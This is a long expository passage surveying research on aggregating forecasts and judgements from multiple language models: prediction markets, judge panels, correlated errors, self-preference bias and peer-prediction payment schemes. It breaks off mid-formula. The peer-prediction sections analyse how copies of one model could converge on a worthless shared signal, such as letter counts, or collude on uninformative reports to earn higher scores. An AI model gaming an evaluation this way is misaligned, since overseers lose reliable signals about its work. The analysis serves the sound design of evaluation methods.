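Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested such rules on 254 yes/no questions from Manifold Markets, where people bet play money and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. The 15 models ranged from Mistral 7B, which runs on an ordinary computer, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None could search the internet.

On the first 208 questions, individual models scored between 0.273 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.413 (Mistral 7B). But some models' training data probably included the answers. Claude Sonnet was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, but only 44% of the later ones. Douven therefore compared the aggregation rules on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, and trained two of the rules on 160 earlier questions.

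| Forecast | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Every single model | worse than 0.264 |
| Average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |

Logistic regression multiplies each model's forecast by a learned weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into a probability. In its usual form, with a constant b:

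forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁p₁ + … + w₁₅p₁₅))

The neural network could also learn more complicated patterns, such as trusting one model only when two others disagree. It ranked the questions slightly better than the regression but had a worse Brier score. Douven concludes that a weighted sum captures most of the benefit. That seems right for these data, but the network had about 3,100 adjustable numbers and only 160 questions to learn from, so it might have missed a useful pattern.

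Forecasting 50% on every question (the second row of the table) would have beaten all 15 models and achieved most of the regression's improvement over the plain average, which makes the gain from learned weights less impressive. The regression beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead came from avoiding some very bad scores, as a cautious forecaster would.

Caution does not explain everything, though. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the plain average gave the event that happened a higher probability 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. The regression did so 63.3% of the time and the network 65.7%. The margin of error is about 11 points, so the learned rules probably found information that the average had lost.

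They seem to have found it partly by subtraction. Nine of the 15 weights in the regression were negative. When Douven searched for simple formulas that imitate the network, the simplest useful one took Gemini Pro's forecast, subtracted Claude Haiku's and squeezed the difference into a probability. This formula can only give answers between 27% and 73%, yet it scored 0.243 on the 94 questions. (About half of those questions were also in the data behind the formula, so the score is somewhat flattering.)

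Douven argues that the regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were unlike the others'. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Larger tests support the general idea. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information. It divided them into 16 groups, and the forecasters in each group had more than 1,000 questions in common. In 11 groups, a weighted combination of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one, and in the other five it came within 5%. The groups averaged about 70 pairs each, so this is better evidence that good pairs exist than that anyone could pick them in advance. Adding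 more models did not consistently help.

Aitchison and colleagues gave their models news and other background before asking for forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. They then tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best mix used four of the models, and removing Grok 4 worsened its score most, although Grok was only the third most accurate on its own. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were largely interchangeable, while Grok's forecasts differed more from theirs. The researchers chose the best mix on the same questions they scored it on, so that exact mix may not be the best on other questions.

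### The models against the market

Human traders did much better than Douven's models. On the 208 questions, the models' average scored 0.266 and the market's closing price scored 0.098. Closing prices reflect news the models could not have seen, so Douven also looked up the price on the date each model's training data ended. At the latest of these dates, in August 2025, the market scored 0.132, about half the models' score.

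That comparison favors the market, because about three quarters of the questions had already closed by then and the market was scored on their closing prices. The three GPT models allow a fairer comparison, because their training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had closed. At that date the market scored 0.204, and the GPT models scored between 0.328 and 0.347. The market still clearly beat the models, but it was not far ahead of a constant forecast of 50%.

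Douven credits the market's lead to traders who bring different knowledge and react to one another's bets. Models can trade as well, but copies of one model have little new information to exchange. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on questions about common misconceptions. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of 40 copies did no better. The correlation was 0.40 between models from different families. These were quiz questions with known answers, so the figures may not hold for forecasts.

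Newer systems that can search for news have come much closer to matching skilled human forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* cover 173 bots and 297 questions from early 2026, and professional forecasters finished only narrowly ahead. But *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, argues that nobody has established whether the top systems on another leaderboard forecast independently or rework market prices. If several models start from the same price, their agreement mostly shows that they used the same number.

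### Three models that expect too much to happen

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single oracle with some noise, worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. (The usual formula gives 1.2.)

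These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both errors in each pair include the same outcome. If two people independently guess probabilities at random, anywhere from 0 to 100%, for a series of coin tosses, the toss adds a variance of 1/4 to both errors and each person's guessing adds only 1/12. The correlation between their errors is therefore (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, almost exactly what Spiro found. Two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1, because they would always give the same probability and so make identical errors.

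The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. This makes it more likely that the similar gap in Schoenegger and colleagues' 31 questions reflected a real bias. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still give an overestimate of about 11 points.

Subtracting those 11 points from every forecast would improve the average's Brier score by about 0.11², or 0.012. That would close little of the gap to the Metaculus community, which scored 0.084, while Claude, the best of the three models, scored 0.161. Human forecasters could also follow the news, while the models saw only the question and some background. Correcting each topic separately might help more, because the models' lean was 25 points on technology and only 7 on geopolitics.

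The models may have learned this bias from people. Before ChatGPT came out, the Metaculus community's forecasts on technology questions were also too high, by 25 points, and its errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Five topics are too few to confirm this, and the community's technology figure is based on only 16 questions.

### Three models that say "buy"

A shared lean is easier to see when the models must choose between two answers. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily buy or sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. A call counted as correct if the stock moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next month.

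In 189 cases, all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day. In calm markets, 97.0% of these cases were unanimous calls to buy. After a month in which the market had fallen, the figure was still 95.6%. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, and the average model 60.1%. A majority of three independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

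The correlation follows almost automatically from the lean. Advisers who always say "buy" are right together when a stock rises and wrong together when it falls, even if they reasoned in completely different ways. Zhang proves that as this lean grows, the accuracy of a unanimous "buy" approaches the share of all stocks that rise. In calm markets that share was 53.2%, and the unanimous calls were right 61.9% of the time. The difference may reflect some skill at picking stocks, but it could also be luck, because the calls overlap in time and the stocks tend to move together.

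Zhang's figures probably overstate how often the models agreed. Claude alone made 1,109 calls, so on most days at least one of the other two made no call on the stock in question. Zhang left out advice to hold a stock, which would often have been a milder form of disagreement.

DeepSeek, whose calls differed most from the other models', may have provided the most useful information. It recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls, compared with 8.5% for Gemini and 1.8% for Claude. When more of DeepSeek's calls were to sell, the Nasdaq-100 index tended to do worse over the following month (correlation −0.35). A majority vote would almost always lose that warning, but a rule with learned weights could use it. Zhang calls the result borderline because it comes from one of six such tests, in a period with only one large fall, and DeepSeek typically made only four calls a day.

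## Panels of models used as judges

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but someone has to judge whether a summary is clear or a piece of medical advice is sound. Developers often give this job to other language models because experts can't grade enough of the work. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), researchers had ten models each diagnose 300 patients and wanted four scores for each attempt, or 12,000 in all. That was far more than their expert panel could give, so they had three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do the scoring and used 300 expert scores to adjust the results. The three models agreed closely with each other and fairly well with the experts, though they marked more strictly than the experts did.

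Agreement with the experts is good evidence that the judges work, but when the judges agree with each other, that is good evidence only if they don't make the same mistakes.

### From one judge to three

Early on, most developers used a single judge, usually GPT-4. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that this was expensive and that GPT-4 favoured related models. It ranked another version of GPT-4 second among chatbots, while votes by human users put that version fourth.

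Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tried a panel of three smaller models instead: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge compared a model's answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong, and the majority decided. The table shows how well the verdicts matched those of human graders on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

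| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline in this comparison. When the researchers told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725, which closed about 70% of the gap. The panel also did barely better than its best member, and slightly worse than that member on HotpotQA.

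The panel's clearer advantage was consistency. On harder questions that took several searches to answer, GPT-3.5 scored some models too high and others too low. The differences between its scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the panel. Pooling judges from different companies evidently cancels some of their individual biases, but not the ones they all share.

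### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers had met this problem long before. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority's output. The method assumes that separately written programs fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities.

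Each student wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

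The programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given case is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that two or more fail is then:

P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₀ · Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

where the last term is the chance that exactly one fails. With the failure rates in the experiment, this comes to about 127 cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

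Some of the shared faults came from ordinary gaps in knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer with limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

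Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper drew fairly modest conclusions from one small problem. The researchers allowed that a vote might still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently. The question is topical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, the method's main drawback was its cost, and language models now write programs cheaply.

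The students made the same mistakes even though they had different educations and worked alone. Language models that learned from much of the same text have even more in common.

### Nine judges and a hundred people

Kohli measured what this does to a panel of nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two explanations better accounts for what happened between two events.

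A hundred people had already labelled every item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Each judge's results on a dataset form an error vector, a list of 1,000 entries with a 1 for every mistake and a 0 for every correct answer. The correlation between two judges' vectors measures how much their mistakes overlap.

Two judges that are each wrong on 32% of items, about the average on MNLI, would both be wrong on 10% of items if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.391, both would be wrong on 19%.

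The figure of 0.391 is the average over the 36 pairs of judges on MNLI, and it makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges already supply 1.96 of these on average, so the last four add only 0.22.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
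| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. In each of the three most correlated pairs on MNLI, the judges came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 had little effect. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. In school mathematics, by contrast, separate chains of reasoning tend to go wrong in different ways.

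The judges also shared a bias toward finding contradictions. All nine were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. In about half of these cases, they labeled as a contradiction something that most people did not.

### What a unanimous verdict is worth

Some developers use unanimity as a safety rule. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), for example, studies panels that accept a model's database code only when every judge approves it. In Kohli's MNLI data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them (90.9%). When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

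Unanimity is therefore a useful way to sort items into safer and riskier ones, but a poor guarantee.

### Where the 94% comes from

To predict how accurate the panel would be if its judges voted independently, Kohli measured each judge's answer patterns, such as how often it answers "contradiction" when people say "neutral". Kohli measured these separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot, then used them to simulate each judge's vote independently, 10,000 times per item. The simulated panel was about 94% accurate on MNLI, 22 points above the real panel's 72.0%.

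But the 94% average gives too much weight to the easiest verdicts, so it isn't quite the accuracy of that imaginary panel. The simulation predicts accuracy separately for each pattern of votes, such as almost 100% for a unanimous verdict, 72% for a five-to-four split and 49% when two labels get four votes each. Kohli averaged these predictions according to how often the real panel produced each pattern. The real panel was unanimous on 32% of items, and independent judges would be unanimous much less often.

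A simpler calculation avoids this. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy. Nine independent judges with that accuracy would reach the right verdict on 87% of items if all their mistakes fell on the same wrong label, and on about 94% if their mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong labels. The shortfall is then between 15 and 22 points. This assumes that every item is equally hard, and a realistic mix of easy and hard items would reduce the shortfall further. The panel still does much worse than independent judges would, but the size of the gap is less certain than Kohli's margin of error (19.5 to 24.1 points) implies.

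### Items without a firm right answer

Kohli's datasets contain many items that people dispute, and a third of the sample came from the most disputed part of each dataset. If 49 people say "neutral", 49 say "follows" and two say "contradicts", a judge who picks either of the first two hasn't really made a mistake. But if nine judges all pick the one scored as wrong, their errors would look strongly correlated.

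Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third of the items. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer.

Two of Kohli's checks show that disputed items can't be the main explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test with a fixed answer key in which judges choose the better of two responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, but the error correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99.

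The RewardBench result has its own weakness, because faulty keys matter more when judges are accurate, as they did on the leaderboards. Suppose two judges each seem to be wrong on 8% of items, but a quarter of these apparent errors are mistakes in the key. Even if the judges' real errors were independent, the correlation between their apparent errors would be 0.23. Faulty keys could therefore account for part of the 0.44, though probably not all of it. The 179 undisputed items are better evidence on this point, though there are few of them.

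Another way to deal with disputed items is to drop the idea of a right answer and compare the panel with the whole range of human opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* did this for a newer panel on the same three datasets. Let hₗ be the share of people who chose label l. The expected squared error of one randomly chosen person's label, as an estimate of all the shares, is 1 − Σhₗ². With m people it is m times smaller. If J is the average of this quantity over all items and E is the panel's own average squared error, then:

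number of people the panel is worth = J / E

The panel of 32 judges was equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI, so by this measure, too, its effective size is far below 32. However, a panel scores lower when its judges agree on the most popular answer. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% across three labels, a panel that unanimously picks the first label has identified the majority view, but it would still be equivalent to only about two people. The measure is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know how much people disagree than to one who wants a verdict.

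### Hard items and shared weaknesses

Judges can also look dependent simply because the same items are hard for all of them. Kohli uses three levels of human disagreement to allow for this, but these levels are coarse.

With ten difficulty levels instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the MNLI gap, up from 6.8%. Across the datasets, between 66% and 87% of the gap remained unexplained. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items at the same difficulty level, which preserves the judge's error rate at each level but breaks any other link between judges. The average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060.

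These checks show that how hard people find an item does not explain the judges' shared errors. How hard models find it could still explain them, because every difficulty level is based on human disagreement. A sentence that is obvious to people but misleads all nine models counts as easy. If every item had its own difficulty level, difficulty might explain nearly all of the shared errors, as it does for copies of one model.

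Someone relying on the verdict doesn't need to know which description is right, because the votes overlap just as much either way. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. If the items were hard for any reader, replacing the judges would achieve little, so it would help to know whether a panel of people has the same problem.

### The comparison with people

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, around twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the hundred on record. The estimates correspond to correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

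The comparison favours people, because the most common human answer is correct by definition. If most people misread a sentence, their mistake counts as the right answer and the models that read it properly are marked wrong. The simulated people can therefore never share a mistake as the models can. Careless labelling also lowers the correlation, because the slips fall on different items, so a higher effective number doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

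The simulation also draws its ten people at random from a large pool, and a real panel of colleagues with the same training might agree more. Still, the human figures suggest that a good part of the models' correlation comes from the models rather than the sentences.

### Better than average, worse than the best

Kohli found that the panel did no better than its best member, while Verga and colleagues recommended panels. Kohli reconciles the two by pointing out that a panel can easily beat the average judge. (Verga and colleagues in fact compared their panel with each judge separately, and it narrowly beat the best one on two of the three sets.)

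A panel can be more accurate than its average judge but less accurate than its best one. Suppose three judges grade 100 answers. Judge A makes 10 mistakes. B and C make 30 each, 20 of them on the same answers. If B and C are both right wherever A is wrong, the majority corrects A's 10 mistakes, along with the 10 that B makes alone and the 10 that C makes alone. It is wrong only on the 20 answers that B and C both misjudge, where they outvote A. The panel scores 80%, above the judges' average of 77% but below A's 90%.

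In Kohli's study, the panel beat the average judge on MNLI by 4.5 points and the best judge by 0.2 points, a difference within the margin of error. It lost to the best judge by 6.5 points on SNLI and by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by their past accuracy barely helped.

As with the questions on Colombian law, picking the best model requires an answer key, and here the best judge varied between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI, at 84.2%, but scored 68.3% on MNLI, nearly four points below the panel. A developer with a few hundred expert labels for the specific task can test the judges and may well do better with one of them than with the panel.

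### Judges that favour their own answers

In all these tasks, a judge labels a sentence or compares two responses written by others. Judges share another influence when they grade work that they or related models wrote. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

The difficulty in measuring it is that a good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. They had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer:

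self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. Its figures imply that its answers had an average rank of about 1.7 from itself and 4.7 from the other judges. The difference for Claude Opus 5 was only 0.97, but this is close to the maximum possible because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. This limit makes the differences hard to compare between strong and weak models.

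Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which judges were right about any particular answer. But the average rank in a list of eight is 4.5, and the judges ranked their own answers 3.4 on average, so they can't all have been right about their own.

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by 0.09 places. Removing the list of grading criteria left it about the same, at 1.26 places. It was weaker in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

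The judges probably respond to something in the text itself. Part of the explanation may be familiarity, which researchers measure by perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were similarly familiar to the judges. Among the most familiar quarter of answers, self-preference remained clear on programming tasks but almost vanished on medical ones. On the programming tasks, it was stronger when the judge correctly guessed that it had written the answer. These results suggest that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference.

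### Relatives on the panel

Judges favour their relatives too. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers, and the researchers say they can't separate the two effects. The averages do allow a rough separation, however. If a model's preference for its own answers is x and its preference for its sibling's is y, both measured against judges from other families, then:

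(x + y)/2 = 1.27 and x − y/7 = 1.22

The second equation holds because one of the seven "other" judges is the sibling. Solving the two equations gives about 1.4 places for a model's own answers and 1.2 for its sibling's. Most of the apparent self-preference in this study may be a preference for the family's style.

Evidence from other tasks is similar but weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that work with images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, and in nine of 12 pairings among models based on Qwen, the judge favoured the related model. Twelve coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. Goel and colleagues provide firmer support, having found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

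A mixed panel reduces this bias without removing it. In Ansari and colleagues' study, two of the eight judges came from the same family as the model that wrote each answer, so averaging all eight rankings would cut the family's advantage from 1.27 places to about 0.3. The advantage also varies by family, because the GPT judges favoured their own answers far more than the Qwen judges did. If a panel includes relatives of only some of the models it grades, the other models get no such advantage.

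Even an unbiased ranking shows only which answers are better than others, and the top answer may still not be good enough. Judging the answers against an outside standard can show whether any of them is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models for the research group Epoch AI, using tasks from the group's own work. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), such tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch judges the models' work as it would judge a person's. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

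## Peer prediction among copies of one model

Epoch's staff can mark a model's work because they know what good work in their field looks like. When nobody has such a standard, an operator who wants careful reports can only compare the reporters with one another. Peer prediction does this by rewarding a reporter more when its report helps to predict another reporter's. Economists developed it for people who review products or grade essays, and researchers now also use it to score and train language models.

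Peer prediction has mathematical guarantees that voting lacks, but they assume that reporters cheat one at a time and have nothing in common beyond the knowledge the operator wants. Neither assumption is safe for copies of one model.

### Paying for predictions instead of agreement

A simple payment for agreement can make lying profitable. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers like it 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A customer who dislikes it should conclude that it is probably bad, but that the next customer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If reviewers are paid for matching the next review, the unhappy customer can expect to earn more by writing "good".

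Miller and colleagues pay for prediction instead, without asking reviewers to predict anything. The operator knows the figures above and uses each review to calculate the chance that the next one will be "good", which is 71% after a "good" review and 54% after a "bad" one. The reviewer's payment depends on the probability that the operator had calculated for the review that actually comes next:

payment = log Pr(next review | own review)

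Someone paid in this way does best, on average, when the operator's forecast matches their own beliefs. The unhappy customer believes in the 54%, and only an honest "bad" makes the operator use that figure. Honesty earns −0.69 on average, compared with about −0.75 for a false "good". (The operator can add a constant to make the payments positive, or multiply them to make a careful review worth the trouble.)

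This works only if the reviewer agrees with the operator's calculation. Before any reviews come in, the two need a common prior, meaning the same beliefs about how often products are good and how often customers like each kind. A reviewer who knows that the next customer is a harsh critic no longer believes the 54% figure, and a false review might bring the operator's forecast closer to what that reviewer expects. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past reviews and letting reviewers report any extra beliefs. Prelec's truth serum avoids the problem by asking everyone for a prediction.

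Even with a common prior, honesty is only one of several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing their own strategy alone. If all the other reviewers are honest, honesty earns the most on average. But if they all write "good" whatever they think, the best reply is to write "good" too, because the operator then gives a 71% probability to another "good" review, which is certain to come. Each reviewer earns log 0.71, or −0.34, every time without having to try the product, while honest reviewers average −0.63.

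Miller and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could collude for higher payments. It is unclear whether people do this. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites three experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

### Paying for shared information

Later schemes remove the reward for always giving the same answer by asking many similar questions. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called correlated agreement. In its simplest form, a reporter gains a point when its answer matches a peer's answer to the same question, and loses a point when it matches the peer's answer to a different question. A reporter that always says "good" matches equally often in both cases, so it earns nothing on average.

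A more general principle lies behind such schemes. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each reporter the mutual information between its reports and a peer's. This is a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. In its standard form, for reports X and Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ Pr(x,y) · log₂( Pr(x,y) / (Pr(x)·Pr(y)) )

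The unit is the bit. Independent reports share zero bits. Reports that always match, and that split evenly between two options, share one bit.

Mutual information is useful here because processing an observation can't increase the information it shares with the peer's report. A reporter therefore can't gain by changing some answers, adding noise or otherwise altering what it observed, even if the peer is lying. This is stronger than Miller and colleagues' guarantee, which requires an honest peer. However, the payments stay the same if everyone swaps "good" and "bad", and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that an operator who doesn't know the prior can't generally pay more for honest reports than for reports swapped this way.

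The operator sees a limited number of answers and has to estimate how much information they share. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, point out that no estimate of the standard formula from a fixed number of questions is right on average, and prove that any useful measure that can be estimated correctly on average needs at least four questions. With four or five questions and two possible answers, the only such measure is (ad − bc)², up to a constant factor, where a and d are the probabilities of the two ways two reporters' answers can match, and b and c are the probabilities of the two ways they can differ.

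### A worthless feature that pays ten times as much

Suppose that two reporters grade essays as good or bad. Half of the essays are good, and each reporter is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of essays. Each of the two possible matches then has a probability of 34% and each mismatch 16%, so the reports share:

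2 × 0.34 × log₂(0.34/0.25) + 2 × 0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.25) ≈ 0.096 bits

Now suppose that both reporters ignore the essay and write "good" whenever its title has an even number of letters. If that is true of half the titles, the reports always match and share a full bit. The reporters earn about ten times as much for reports that contain nothing about the quality of the essays. Other payment rules have the same weakness to a lesser degree:

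| What the operator pays for | Honest grading | Counting letters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Agreement on the same essay minus agreement on different essays | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| (ad − bc)² | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 7.7 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.096 | 1 | 10.5 |

This doesn't contradict Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem, which compares an honest report only with other reports that the reporter could have produced from the same observation. If the observation is an opinion of the essay, the letter count is a separate piece of information. A reporter who could submit both would score 1.096 bits, so full disclosure would still score highest. But the form has room for only one word, and the letter count scores higher than the opinion. Truth-telling scores highest only if, once a reporter has given its opinion, nothing else it knows would help to predict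 its peer's report.

A reporter can't profit from this shortcut alone. If its peer grades honestly, a report based on letters shares no information with the peer's report and earns nothing. The shortcut works only if both reporters use it, and then neither gains by returning to honest grading alone. People would have to agree on a feature or each pick an obvious one. Copies of one model process the same text in the same way, so they might use the same feature without agreeing on it. Even different models matched more often than chance on the random strings used by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues.

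Using copies also weakens the link between payment and accuracy, even when the copies report honestly. The figure of 0.096 bits assumes that the reporters make independent mistakes. At a temperature near zero, two copies with the same prompt give the same grade every time. If half of those grades are "good", the two copies' grades share a full bit of information, whether the model is right about 80% of the essays or 50%.

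### Cheap signals and spot checks

Gao and colleagues had already made a general argument of this kind about students who grade each other's work. Students who only glance at an essay will all see the same length, formatting and grammar, though these may reveal little about its quality.

Gao and colleagues prove that for any scheme that works for three or more reporters and runs without advance knowledge of how their observations are related, there are situations in which honest reporting is not the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. The scheme's only input is the reports, so payments depend on their statistical pattern. Of any two patterns, one pays at least as well as the other. In some situations, a glance produces the better-paid pattern and careful reading produces the other, and nothing in the reports shows which pattern came from careful reading. If reading also takes effort, students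 can prefer to glance even when both patterns pay the same.

Their remedy is to have a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, check some of the essays. The operator could use peer prediction for the rest, or simply pay a flat amount for them. Surprisingly, the flat payment needs no more spot checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined, and often fewer. If careful reading costs a student c in effort, and raises the expected reward on a checked essay by g, reading becomes worthwhile under the flat payment once the share of checked essays reaches:

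p = c / g

In the essay example, suppose that reading an essay takes effort worth 0.03 points, the assistant is always right, and the reward is agreement on the same essay minus agreement on different essays. A careful reader earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked essay, and a letter counter earns nothing, so checking 10% of the essays is enough to offset the effort of reading. But if the operator uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays, letter counters earn 0.5 on each of them and honest readers earn 0.18. Honest reading then becomes the equilibrium with the higher payoff only if the assistant checks about 56% of the essays.

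Peer prediction makes matters worse because it rewards each student for doing what the others do, and the spot checks have to outweigh that reward. A flat reward doesn't depend on what the other students do. The researchers had used such a system in a large class over three years and report that it worked well. They count only spot checks in their comparison and ignore the size of the rewards, which is reasonable when the rewards are marks or points.

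### Paying only for what cheaper signals leave out

Two years later, *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) offered a reply that needs no trusted grader. Its example is the question of which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida. An expert who knows the answer is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida, and might do better under ordinary peer prediction by saying Florida too.

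Their scheme therefore invites reporters to give the cheap answers alongside the considered one. It pays for each level of information separately, and only for what the cheaper levels leave out. For essays with signals about length, writing style and quality, a reporter earns:

a₁ · I(own reports; peer's length signal)
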